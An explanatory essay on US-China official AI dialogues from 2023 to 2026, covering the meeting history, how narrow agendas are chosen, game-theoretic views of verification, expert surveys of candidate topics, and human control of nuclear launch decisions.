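# Narrow AI dialogues between great powers and how their agendas are designed

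## What a bilateral AI dialogue is, and the American-Chinese talks since 2023

A bilateral AI dialogue is a series of official talks between two governments about the risks or uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The most important is between the United States and China, which have the largest AI companies and compete hard over the technology. American officials restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese officials want those restrictions lifted. The dialogue is instead meant to address a few dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as hackers using AI to attack a power grid or a terrorist group using it to help build a biological weapon. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the talks to stay within "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". She considers a sweeping framework for cooperation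 unrealistic, according to a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, five meetings between the American and Chinese leaders produced some promise or statement about AI. Below that level, the two governments have publicly acknowledged only two conversations about AI, one in Geneva in 2024 and one in New York in 2026.

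### Dialogues, treaties, summits and the United Nations

In a bilateral AI dialogue, officials from two governments meet and explain how each sees a risk. They don't have to agree on a text. In a treaty negotiation, delegations bargain over a text that will bind both states, and they usually need some way to check that the other side complies. A dialogue is therefore easy enough to hold with a rival, but it leaves neither side with anything to enforce. Few observers expect the American-Chinese talks to turn into a treaty negotiation soon. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called a formal AI treaty unlikely, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made the same judgment two and a half years later in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

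A summit is a meeting of leaders. Leaders can commit their governments quickly, but they don't have time to define an "AI incident" or decide who should take calls from the other government. They therefore tend to order a dialogue and leave the content to officials. Every round of American-Chinese AI talks so far has depended on a summit in this way, which gives the officials authority but also ties their schedule to the two presidents' schedules.

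A United Nations process is open to all member states. Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for global AI rules. According to China-US Focus, they want this partly to keep American companies and the American government from having the decisive say, and partly to appeal to developing countries without leading AI firms of their own. American officials have put more effort into the G7, a club of rich democracies that does not include China. The two approaches are partly compatible. In September 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, restated the case for the UN and said that China was also willing to keep talking with the Americans, as Beijing Review reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

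A few terms recur in any account of such talks. Diplomats sort them first by who sits at the table:

- **Track 1** is talks between officials.
- **Track 2** is talks between unofficial experts, such as academics and people from industry, who can try out an idea without committing a government. American and Chinese experts have used these meetings to clarify terminology, go through case studies and simulate crises involving AI.
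- **Track 1.5** mixes officials and unofficial experts.

A **working group** is a standing body of officials from both sides that has a defined task and meets between summits. The American and Chinese militaries have one for crisis communications, which met for two days in Washington in November 2026. A **readout** is one government's published account of a meeting. A point that appears in only one side's readout is stronger evidence of what that government wanted the public to hear than of what the other side accepted.

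A **confidence-building measure** is a step, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other without limiting their weapons. **Nuclear command and control** is the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that a state uses to warn of an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that month, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. Meeting alone with a competitor is much harder than signing a general declaration alongside many other states, and officials needed six months to prepare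 the first meeting.

The two governments held the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, and nobody had expected any. Both governments said they were satisfied with the chance to exchange views. American officials presented the talks as part of "responsibly managing competition", the Biden administration's phrase for keeping the rivalry from turning into conflict.

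Each side also brought a grievance. The Chinese delegation wanted the Americans to reverse their tightening limits on technology transfer. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that it guarded a few technologies closely and left the rest alone. Chinese officials thought the restrictions had become far too broad, since the limits on advanced semiconductors covered anything with a potential military or AI application. They proposed joint research and development projects as an alternative. China-US Focus thought the Americans were unlikely to accept either request, on national security grounds. The White House said in its statement after the meeting that the American delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China.

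One complaint was about access to the technology and the other was about how people use it, so there was no obvious trade between them. The dispute over chips had entered talks about shared dangers at the first meeting. Neither side withdrew, however. Three weeks later, Nathaniel Fick, then the American ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States wanted to continue, and suggested that the two governments could compare how they align their most advanced AI systems with human values.

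No second round followed, but Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official discussion of AI risks then lapsed. By early 2026, prominent Chinese figures were asking for it to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the Track 1 dialogue at Davos in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

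### Beijing, New York and Washington in 2026

The two countries agreed to revive their AI talks when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on it, but it named no topics. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at something broader, a "race to the top" on safety.

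Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks. Chinese officials never confirmed that schedule, and the first conversation did not take place until about four months after the summit, in New York, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations, the two governments' regular negotiations over tariffs and market access.

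For a few days, press reports left it unclear whether the dialogue had begun. On Monday 21 September, the headline of Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) described it as a plan, while that of a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described it as already under way. The Chinese side clarified its position on Thursday, when commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to the English version in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese text of the briefing, which Wallstreetcn carried in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue.

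The word "first" is correct only within that mechanism. The Chinese wording counts meetings from the start of the new channel, but the first intergovernmental AI meeting was in Geneva. The participants were also more senior than before, with a vice premier and a cabinet secretary now leading the talks. In 2024 China-US Focus had guessed that later talks might bring in more senior officials and defence departments, but there is no public sign that defence officials took part in the New York conversation.

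Little is known about what He and Bessent said to each other about AI. The commerce ministry listed the round's trade topics in some detail but gave the AI conversation one sentence. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated that weekend on creating a channel for AI incidents. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiating effort as saying that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn reprinted the commentary as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. This account comes from one unnamed person in a semi-official outlet, but a lack of time is consistent with how little came out.

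The leaders then agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both governments published their accounts around the end of Xi's visit on Saturday 26 September. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared late on the Friday night. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts saw value in the working groups it set up. Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

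### Two names for one dialogue

The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Readers can compare the wording in press reports of the September documents.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
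| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Reported by | Berkowitz | The Straits Times |

The phrases are nearly identical apart from the noun, which suggests that officials had worked from a common text and disagreed about the name but not the substance. In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a future system far more capable than any human. The administration uses it for AI as a whole, so the "SI Dialogue" covers today's AI.

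The word can also mislead because Voice of America (VOA), the American government's international broadcaster, follows the administration's usage even when paraphrasing others. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that SI should benefit all humanity. A paraphrase like this is poor evidence that a Chinese official has adopted the American term.

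The two sides differ more in what they say the dialogue is for. Bessent has described dangers and some practical work on them. In May he spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. In a New York speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Chinese officials speak more about the relationship. Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and mentioned the UN alongside it. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary named practical tasks, including a shared scale of AI risks and rules for reporting incidents. But it also called for the discussion to give China full participation and let more countries be heard,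 two aims that Bessent's descriptions don't include.

Someone who reads only one side's statements will get a lopsided idea of the agenda. The statements don't prove that the two governments want different things from the talks, since Bessent was speaking to American audiences and Guo was answering a question about global governance.

### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, on the margins of the APEC summit. The dialogue had done little to soften the competition in the days before the meeting. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains, including against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Mao Ning replied the next day that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the field, but said the two governments remained in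 contact about the leaders' meeting. The incident channel was not yet working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters, in a report carried by VOA, that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

The Shenzhen meeting produced no written agreement on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding was in none of the written statements. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) included both his words and an account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In the quoted Xinhua passage, Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" in general and did not mention military decisions.

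The September documents had also promised a meeting of the dialogue itself, but **no public record shows that a separate working-level round took place in November 2026**. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that their teams had gone through several rounds of preparation on the agenda and the participants. On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business press on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month, so Caixin's editors evidently did not think the summit had replaced it. By 4 December, neither government had published a readout, a list of participants or a notice of postponement.

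The silence stands out because other American-Chinese bodies promptly reported their meetings that month. The Board of Trade, a new forum for tariff cuts, met by video on 13 November, and both governments had announced the meeting by the next day, according to UDN's *談對等降稅、農產品...鋪路「川習三會」 中美貿易委員會舉行首次會議* (2026). A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23–24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting a day later, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

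The gap has at least three possible explanations. The round may have been delayed, as the first one was. It may have taken place without an announcement, which would be odd given how readily the commerce ministry publicised the September conversation. Or the American side may regard Shenzhen as the promised meeting, since Bessent had said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and "by November" is loose enough to cover it. A delay seems most likely, but the only evidence for it is the lack of an announcement.

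Other contacts between the two countries continued. The two militaries held working group meetings on crisis communications on 2–3 November and on maritime safety on 18–20 November, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes military contacts as growing. As of 4 December 2026, the leaders' next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit at Doral, near Miami, on 14–15 December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time since May, according to an Associated Press report that Dnews published in Greek as *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

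## How topics are chosen, and why the agenda is kept narrow

After the New York talks in September 2026, Bessent said he wanted the two governments to take up the threats of autonomous AI agents that people cannot control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors next, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. By November he had added the testing of advanced models before release to his proposed topics.

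The list leaves out export controls on chips, the subject Chinese officials have complained about most. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving them out can make China less willing to talk. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's diplomacy recalled that Chinese officials had at first given the idea of AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because they were unhappy about the controls.

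### Five tests for a topic

Neither government has published criteria for choosing topics. The former officials and scholars who write about the talks mostly return to five conditions:

- Both sides lose if the risk materialises.
- The discussion reveals few secrets.
- Restraint costs neither side a military or commercial lead.
- Both sides can define the terms in the same way.
- Neither side needs much inspection to know whether the other is complying.

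Attacks by third parties are the clearest case of a shared loss. If a terrorist group used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, it could be catastrophic for both the United States and China. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, accepts this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, even though he expects no good faith from Beijing. Chinese state hacking with AI is not a shared loss, because China would gain from the harm to the United States.

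In the most careful work on secrecy, *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn of two kinds of leak. Participants may pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems, or they may reveal how capable their own country's systems already are. Even sharing safety knowledge can help a rival. For example, developers often steer a model with human feedback, which means training it on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model safer, but also more useful to its owner, including an army. Participants can also reveal information by accident, for instance by explaining which areas of research their country funds.

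Guest and Williams therefore prefer topics such as lessons from national regulation, good practice inside AI companies and how an accident might unfold. They were writing about unofficial meetings, but leaks are a greater risk in official talks because officials know more secrets. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, makes a similar distinction for the official talks. He thinks the two sides can discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

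The condition about military and commercial leads excludes far more topics. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" among military uses of AI, because he sees no other weapon or capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

Definitions cause trouble even when both sides want to talk. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written soon after the Woodside summit, pointed out that "AI" in American-Chinese meetings could mean self-driving cars, facial recognition, ChatGPT or a robot apocalypse. Officials have to pick specific problems before they can disagree usefully. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, adds that a shared phrase can hide different aims. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting China's technology industry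 and national security against foreign threats.

In 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel uses this agreement as an example of a promise that nobody could check. Each side would have had to accept the other's judgment about intent, and neither did. He calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

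Starting with a narrow agenda is also easier for the bureaucracies involved. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued in June 2026 that neither government yet had institutions able to combine technical testing of models, national security authority, industrial policy and diplomacy. One or two topics need only a small team, whereas a broad agenda would require many ministries to agree on positions at once.

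### Promises a government keeps and promises it evades

The need for inspection depends on what each government would do if nobody were watching. Three simple games illustrate this. In each, the United States and China choose whether to keep or break a restraint. The numbers are invented and rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American rank first.

*Illustration: a restraint each side would keep alone*

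| | China keeps | China breaks |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| United States breaks | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by keeping the restraint whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China keeps the restraint, and 2 rather than 1 if China breaks it. China also does better by keeping the restraint, whatever the United States does.

According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), each government already thought that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the 2024 statement saying so. Such a promise needs no inspectors, but it may change very little, since both governments would have behaved the same way without it.

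*Illustration: a restraint each side keeps only if the other does*

| | China keeps | China breaks |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States breaks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

AI incident reporting may be a case where both governments gain if both report honestly, but neither wants to be the only one admitting its failures. The right choice for each then depends on what the other will do. Suppose American officials put the chance that China reports honestly at *p*, and treat the ranks of the four outcomes (4 for the best, 1 for the worst) as amounts. Reporting honestly is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to them, and not doing so is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Honest reporting is better when *p* is above one half.

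Talks can do the most good in this situation, because regular contact may raise each side's estimate of *p* past the threshold without either having to give anything up.

*Illustration: a restraint each side is tempted to evade*

| | China keeps | China breaks |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States breaks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A pause in training powerful models could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would most like the other to stop while it carries on in secret. If each government scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), breaking the pause gives the United States 4 instead of 3 if China keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if China breaks it. China has the same payoffs, so both break the pause and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping it.

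Inspection might solve this problem, though goodwill won't. Suppose that inspectors detect a violation with probability *d*, and that the other government then abandons the pause, which leaves the cheater with 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 3 only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than seven in eight. A decisive lead in AI might be worth a great deal, so a pause would need a kind of inspection that the two countries have never accepted from each other.

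The tables assume that both governments face the same payoffs, which may be wrong. A government that is behind in AI can lose more by not advancing than one that is ahead. The two sides may also disagree about which game they are playing. American officials may offer a testing standard as protection for everyone, while Chinese officials see it as a limit meant to hold their companies back. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

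### What former negotiators think could work

Kimmel asked people experienced in these talks to judge the topics. He did the research at GovAI, an AI governance institute, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven respondents were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Another six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 meetings about it.

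Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between the governments would make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials rated only two topics above 50% feasibility, which presumably means an average above 3, the middle of the scale. These were nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs depend on. Kimmel thinks that a statement of principles might help with the second topic, but that finding and fixing the holes would require close cooperation.

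The AI safety and Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so they differed mainly over how much diplomacy can achieve.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- limiting the help that current or near-future models could give to someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
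- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Only nuclear risk appears on both lists. The former officials doubted that talks would make much progress on the other three top-ranked topics, so those must rank high because they were rated as valuable or because the second group was optimistic about them. Kimmel would nevertheless begin with a working group on these weapons risks. He argues that officials can discuss them in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align.

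Thirteen people are a very small sample. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3, enough to move a topic across the 50% line. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts, and the second group through contacts and referrals, so the respondents may share some of his outlook. He mentions no Chinese officials among them and does not give the nationalities of the AI safety and Track 2 group. The officials' feasibility scores are therefore American guesses about what Beijing would accept. The guesses are well informed, but years of failed talks may have made the officials too pessimistic.

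The combined ranking also depends on how much each score counts. The scores in this table are invented and are not Kimmel's.

| Topic | Feasibility | Value | Equal weights | Feasibility 80%, value 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological and other weapons | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| Nuclear risk | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Security holes in open-source software | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
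| A pause in training | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

If feasibility and value count equally, AI help with weapons ranks first. Nuclear risk overtakes it once feasibility counts for more than 60% of the total, and the software topic also overtakes it above two thirds. A diplomat who needs the first meeting to succeed will tend to weight feasibility heavily, and Kimmel thinks choices made for the first dialogue will have an outsized effect. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon has reason to give value more weight.

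Averaging also gives too high a score to a topic that is important but nearly hopeless. The pause gets 3.0 with equal weights, even though its feasibility score is the lowest possible. Multiplying the two scores penalizes it more, giving it 5 compared with 12.5 for weapons.

### Common ground in written policy

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents, in their original languages, to find overlap in the risks they describe and the governance methods they recommend. This approach can look for common ground without asking anyone to predict how negotiations would go.

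The study found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas. Shared concerns include the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. Shared views include that governance should involve many kinds of organisation and that AI itself can improve safety. Kimmel took some of his twelve topics from this study.

Similar documents also contain plenty of disagreement. Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, found that American and Chinese policy statements differ over the role of the United Nations and the values that AI rules should reflect. The two findings are compatible because governments can agree that AI should be reliable while disagreeing about who should write the rules.

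Overlap between the two governments' written positions is better evidence of shared vocabulary than of what the talks should prioritize. Each government can make its own companies' algorithms more transparent without the other's help, so transparency doesn't need much time in a bilateral meeting. Reliability deserves more. MacCarthy and Schonander include it in their short list of risks for the talks because defective code or mistaken model recommendations could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

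Kimmel proposes that the American government ask the public for more evidence, as it did in 2026 when it set up the Board of Trade. He would ask companies and scientists, among other things, which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government. That question would be a useful filter because it would remove the problems that each country can handle at home.

Events also change the list of topics. The Brookings roadmap suggested talks on sharing data for work on climate and disease, and on labelling the output of AI models. Neither is among the priorities Bessent named in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the push for new talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. Mythos made hacking with AI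 an immediate worry for officials, including at the Treasury, whose secretary warned of attacks on American banks.

Chinese scholars have published their own lists of topics, which partly make up for the lack of Chinese officials in Kimmel's poll. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the talks to have a "bounded scope" that includes cyberattacks, fraud committed with AI, loss of control over autonomous systems and incident reporting, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her list overlaps considerably with what Bessent has asked for. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the talks much further, to employment, climate change and public health. Neither scholar was speaking for the Chinese government.

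### What the two governments leave out

Export controls are the most important topic left off the agenda. The Brookings roadmap called any attempt to settle them in the AI dialogue a "nonstarter", and later writers cite the 2024 Geneva meeting as an example of what happens when they come up. According to McGuire and Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese government sent diplomats who wanted to talk about the controls. Both accounts are American, but they fit the grievances that the two governments published after the meeting, which PBS reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

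In theory, the United States could ease its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer rejects any such deal. One difficulty is that China could keep using the chips even if its safety commitments lapsed, and those commitments are hard to check.

Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already deal with them. This separation held during the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, but the leaders still met three days later. Bessent then said that their understanding on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Formally, however, the two subjects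 are less separate, since the New York conversation on AI took place inside the trade consultations.

**Distillation** means training one model on the output of another to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* accuses Chinese AI labs of doing this to American models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with those labs and so is not neutral, but Trump administration officials and American security agencies have made the same accusation. The Business Times reported that the Chinese government calls the accusation groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. The dispute fails the first test, because copying that harms an American company helps its Chinese competitor. Experts would also struggle to discuss countermeasures without revealing how American companies detect the copying.

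Censorship and surveillance are matters of domestic politics. Kimmel thinks the two governments will never agree on censorship, and that Washington should simply prepare countermeasures. The Brookings roadmap warned that American criticism of Chinese surveillance, however justified, would deadlock the dialogue.

Limits on computing power are hard to negotiate because each country would be tempted to cheat and because there is no obvious formula that both governments would consider fair. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Freezing each country's computing power at today's level would make the American lead permanent, while setting the same ceiling for both might require the United States to give up most of its advantage.

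MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep two newer disputes out of the talks, over open-source models and over Chinese access to the most capable American models. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and Chinese companies use them to spread their technology at home and abroad. The two sides could usefully discuss how to make such models more secure, but American pressure to restrict them would look like an attack on China's competitiveness and would be inconsistent with American policy, which encourages open models at home. On access, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and an American official who offered access in the talks would face fierce opposition in Washington.

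Some Chinese experts also want to keep topics off the agenda, but not the same ones as American officials, who leave out chips so that they can keep their controls on them. Cai wants a bounded agenda partly so that safety does not become an argument for more controls, and does not want AI security to become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats.

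### A comprehensive deal, more pressure or small steps

The most ambitious alternative to narrow talks is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Semafor describes the project as a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

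Under Plan A, the two countries first publicly declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then temporarily stops training new models, probably with checks that computers are only running existing ones, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Auditors work in data centres and chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that this would let each government be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. The plan deters cheating by making violations so easy to detect that they aren't worthwhile, and it also addresses the race to superintelligence. If that race is the main danger, talks about terrorists and software flaws do little to reduce it.

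Friedman makes the best case against it in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Inspection can show whether a government is complying, but it can't give that government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

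The politics look equally difficult. Kimmel expects Beijing to see such proposals as a covert way to contain China. The Chinese foreign ministry has already dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. Trump said after his September meeting with Xi that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

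Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, without depending on an early agreement, and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. If he is right, the American lead would shrink less than critics fear. But the United States would have to move first, and Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

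Hawks in Washington distrust talks of any size. As Kimmel summarizes their case, Chinese negotiators have little reason to concede anything, and long negotiations help them by delaying changes they don't want. Both governments might also enjoy the prestige of a dialogue without intending to do anything. The hawks can point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of its earlier promises on trade and hacking.

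McGuire shares much of this distrust but still wants a dialogue, confined to safety and combined with much tighter export controls. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks stricter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and they would comply with an agreement for fear of detection and reprisal. He considers any agreement reached before then impossible to verify.

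This argument is weakest in assuming that a country falling further behind will want to negotiate. Kimmel draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. McGuire himself writes that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. People who believe this would probably become more suspicious of an agreement as the American lead grew. Some experts also disagree with McGuire about the controls themselves. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found opinion split between those who think safety talks require sustained or tighter controls and those who think the controls must loosen.

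Supporters of small steps respond to the hawks by proposing less ambitious talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of information in which neither side's actions depend on a concession from the other. They call this "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government would explain how it assesses and reduces a particular risk, and then decide for itself what to do. Chinese negotiators would gain little by delaying, because the Americans would not be holding back any policy while they waited for a deal. On this view, even agreed red lines for AI should wait until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

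This modesty makes small steps compatible with much of what the other camps want. McGuire accepts talks confined to safety, and Plan A would need some of the trust between technical experts that regular meetings might build. The obvious objection is that a dialogue that requires no concessions may only confirm what both governments were going to do anyway.

Kimmel argues that a working group should begin with easy exchanges of information and then "ratchet up" to real technical and political cooperation. There is little evidence so far that American-Chinese AI talks develop this way. The Geneva talks led to the nuclear statement six months later, but the two governments then took about eighteen months to agree to talk about AI again.

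## Why human control of nuclear weapons was agreed first

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The agreement is the most specific restraint on AI that both governments have put in writing. It is also extremely narrow, because it concerns only one step in a chain that starts with a satellite and ends with a missile launch.

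### Six stages from sensor to launch

Experts divide nuclear command and control in different ways. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands. A simpler division into six stages makes it easier to see where AI could be used.

| Stage | What happens | Where AI could enter | Covered in Lima? |
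|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars watch for missiles | Picking out a launch in a mass of sensor data | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether an alarm is real | Combining signals and estimating the chance of an attack | No |
| Advice | Staff set out the leader's options | Ranking the options and predicting the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | The leader orders or withholds nuclear use | Choosing in the leader's place | **Yes** |
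| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it | Routing the order around damaged links | No |
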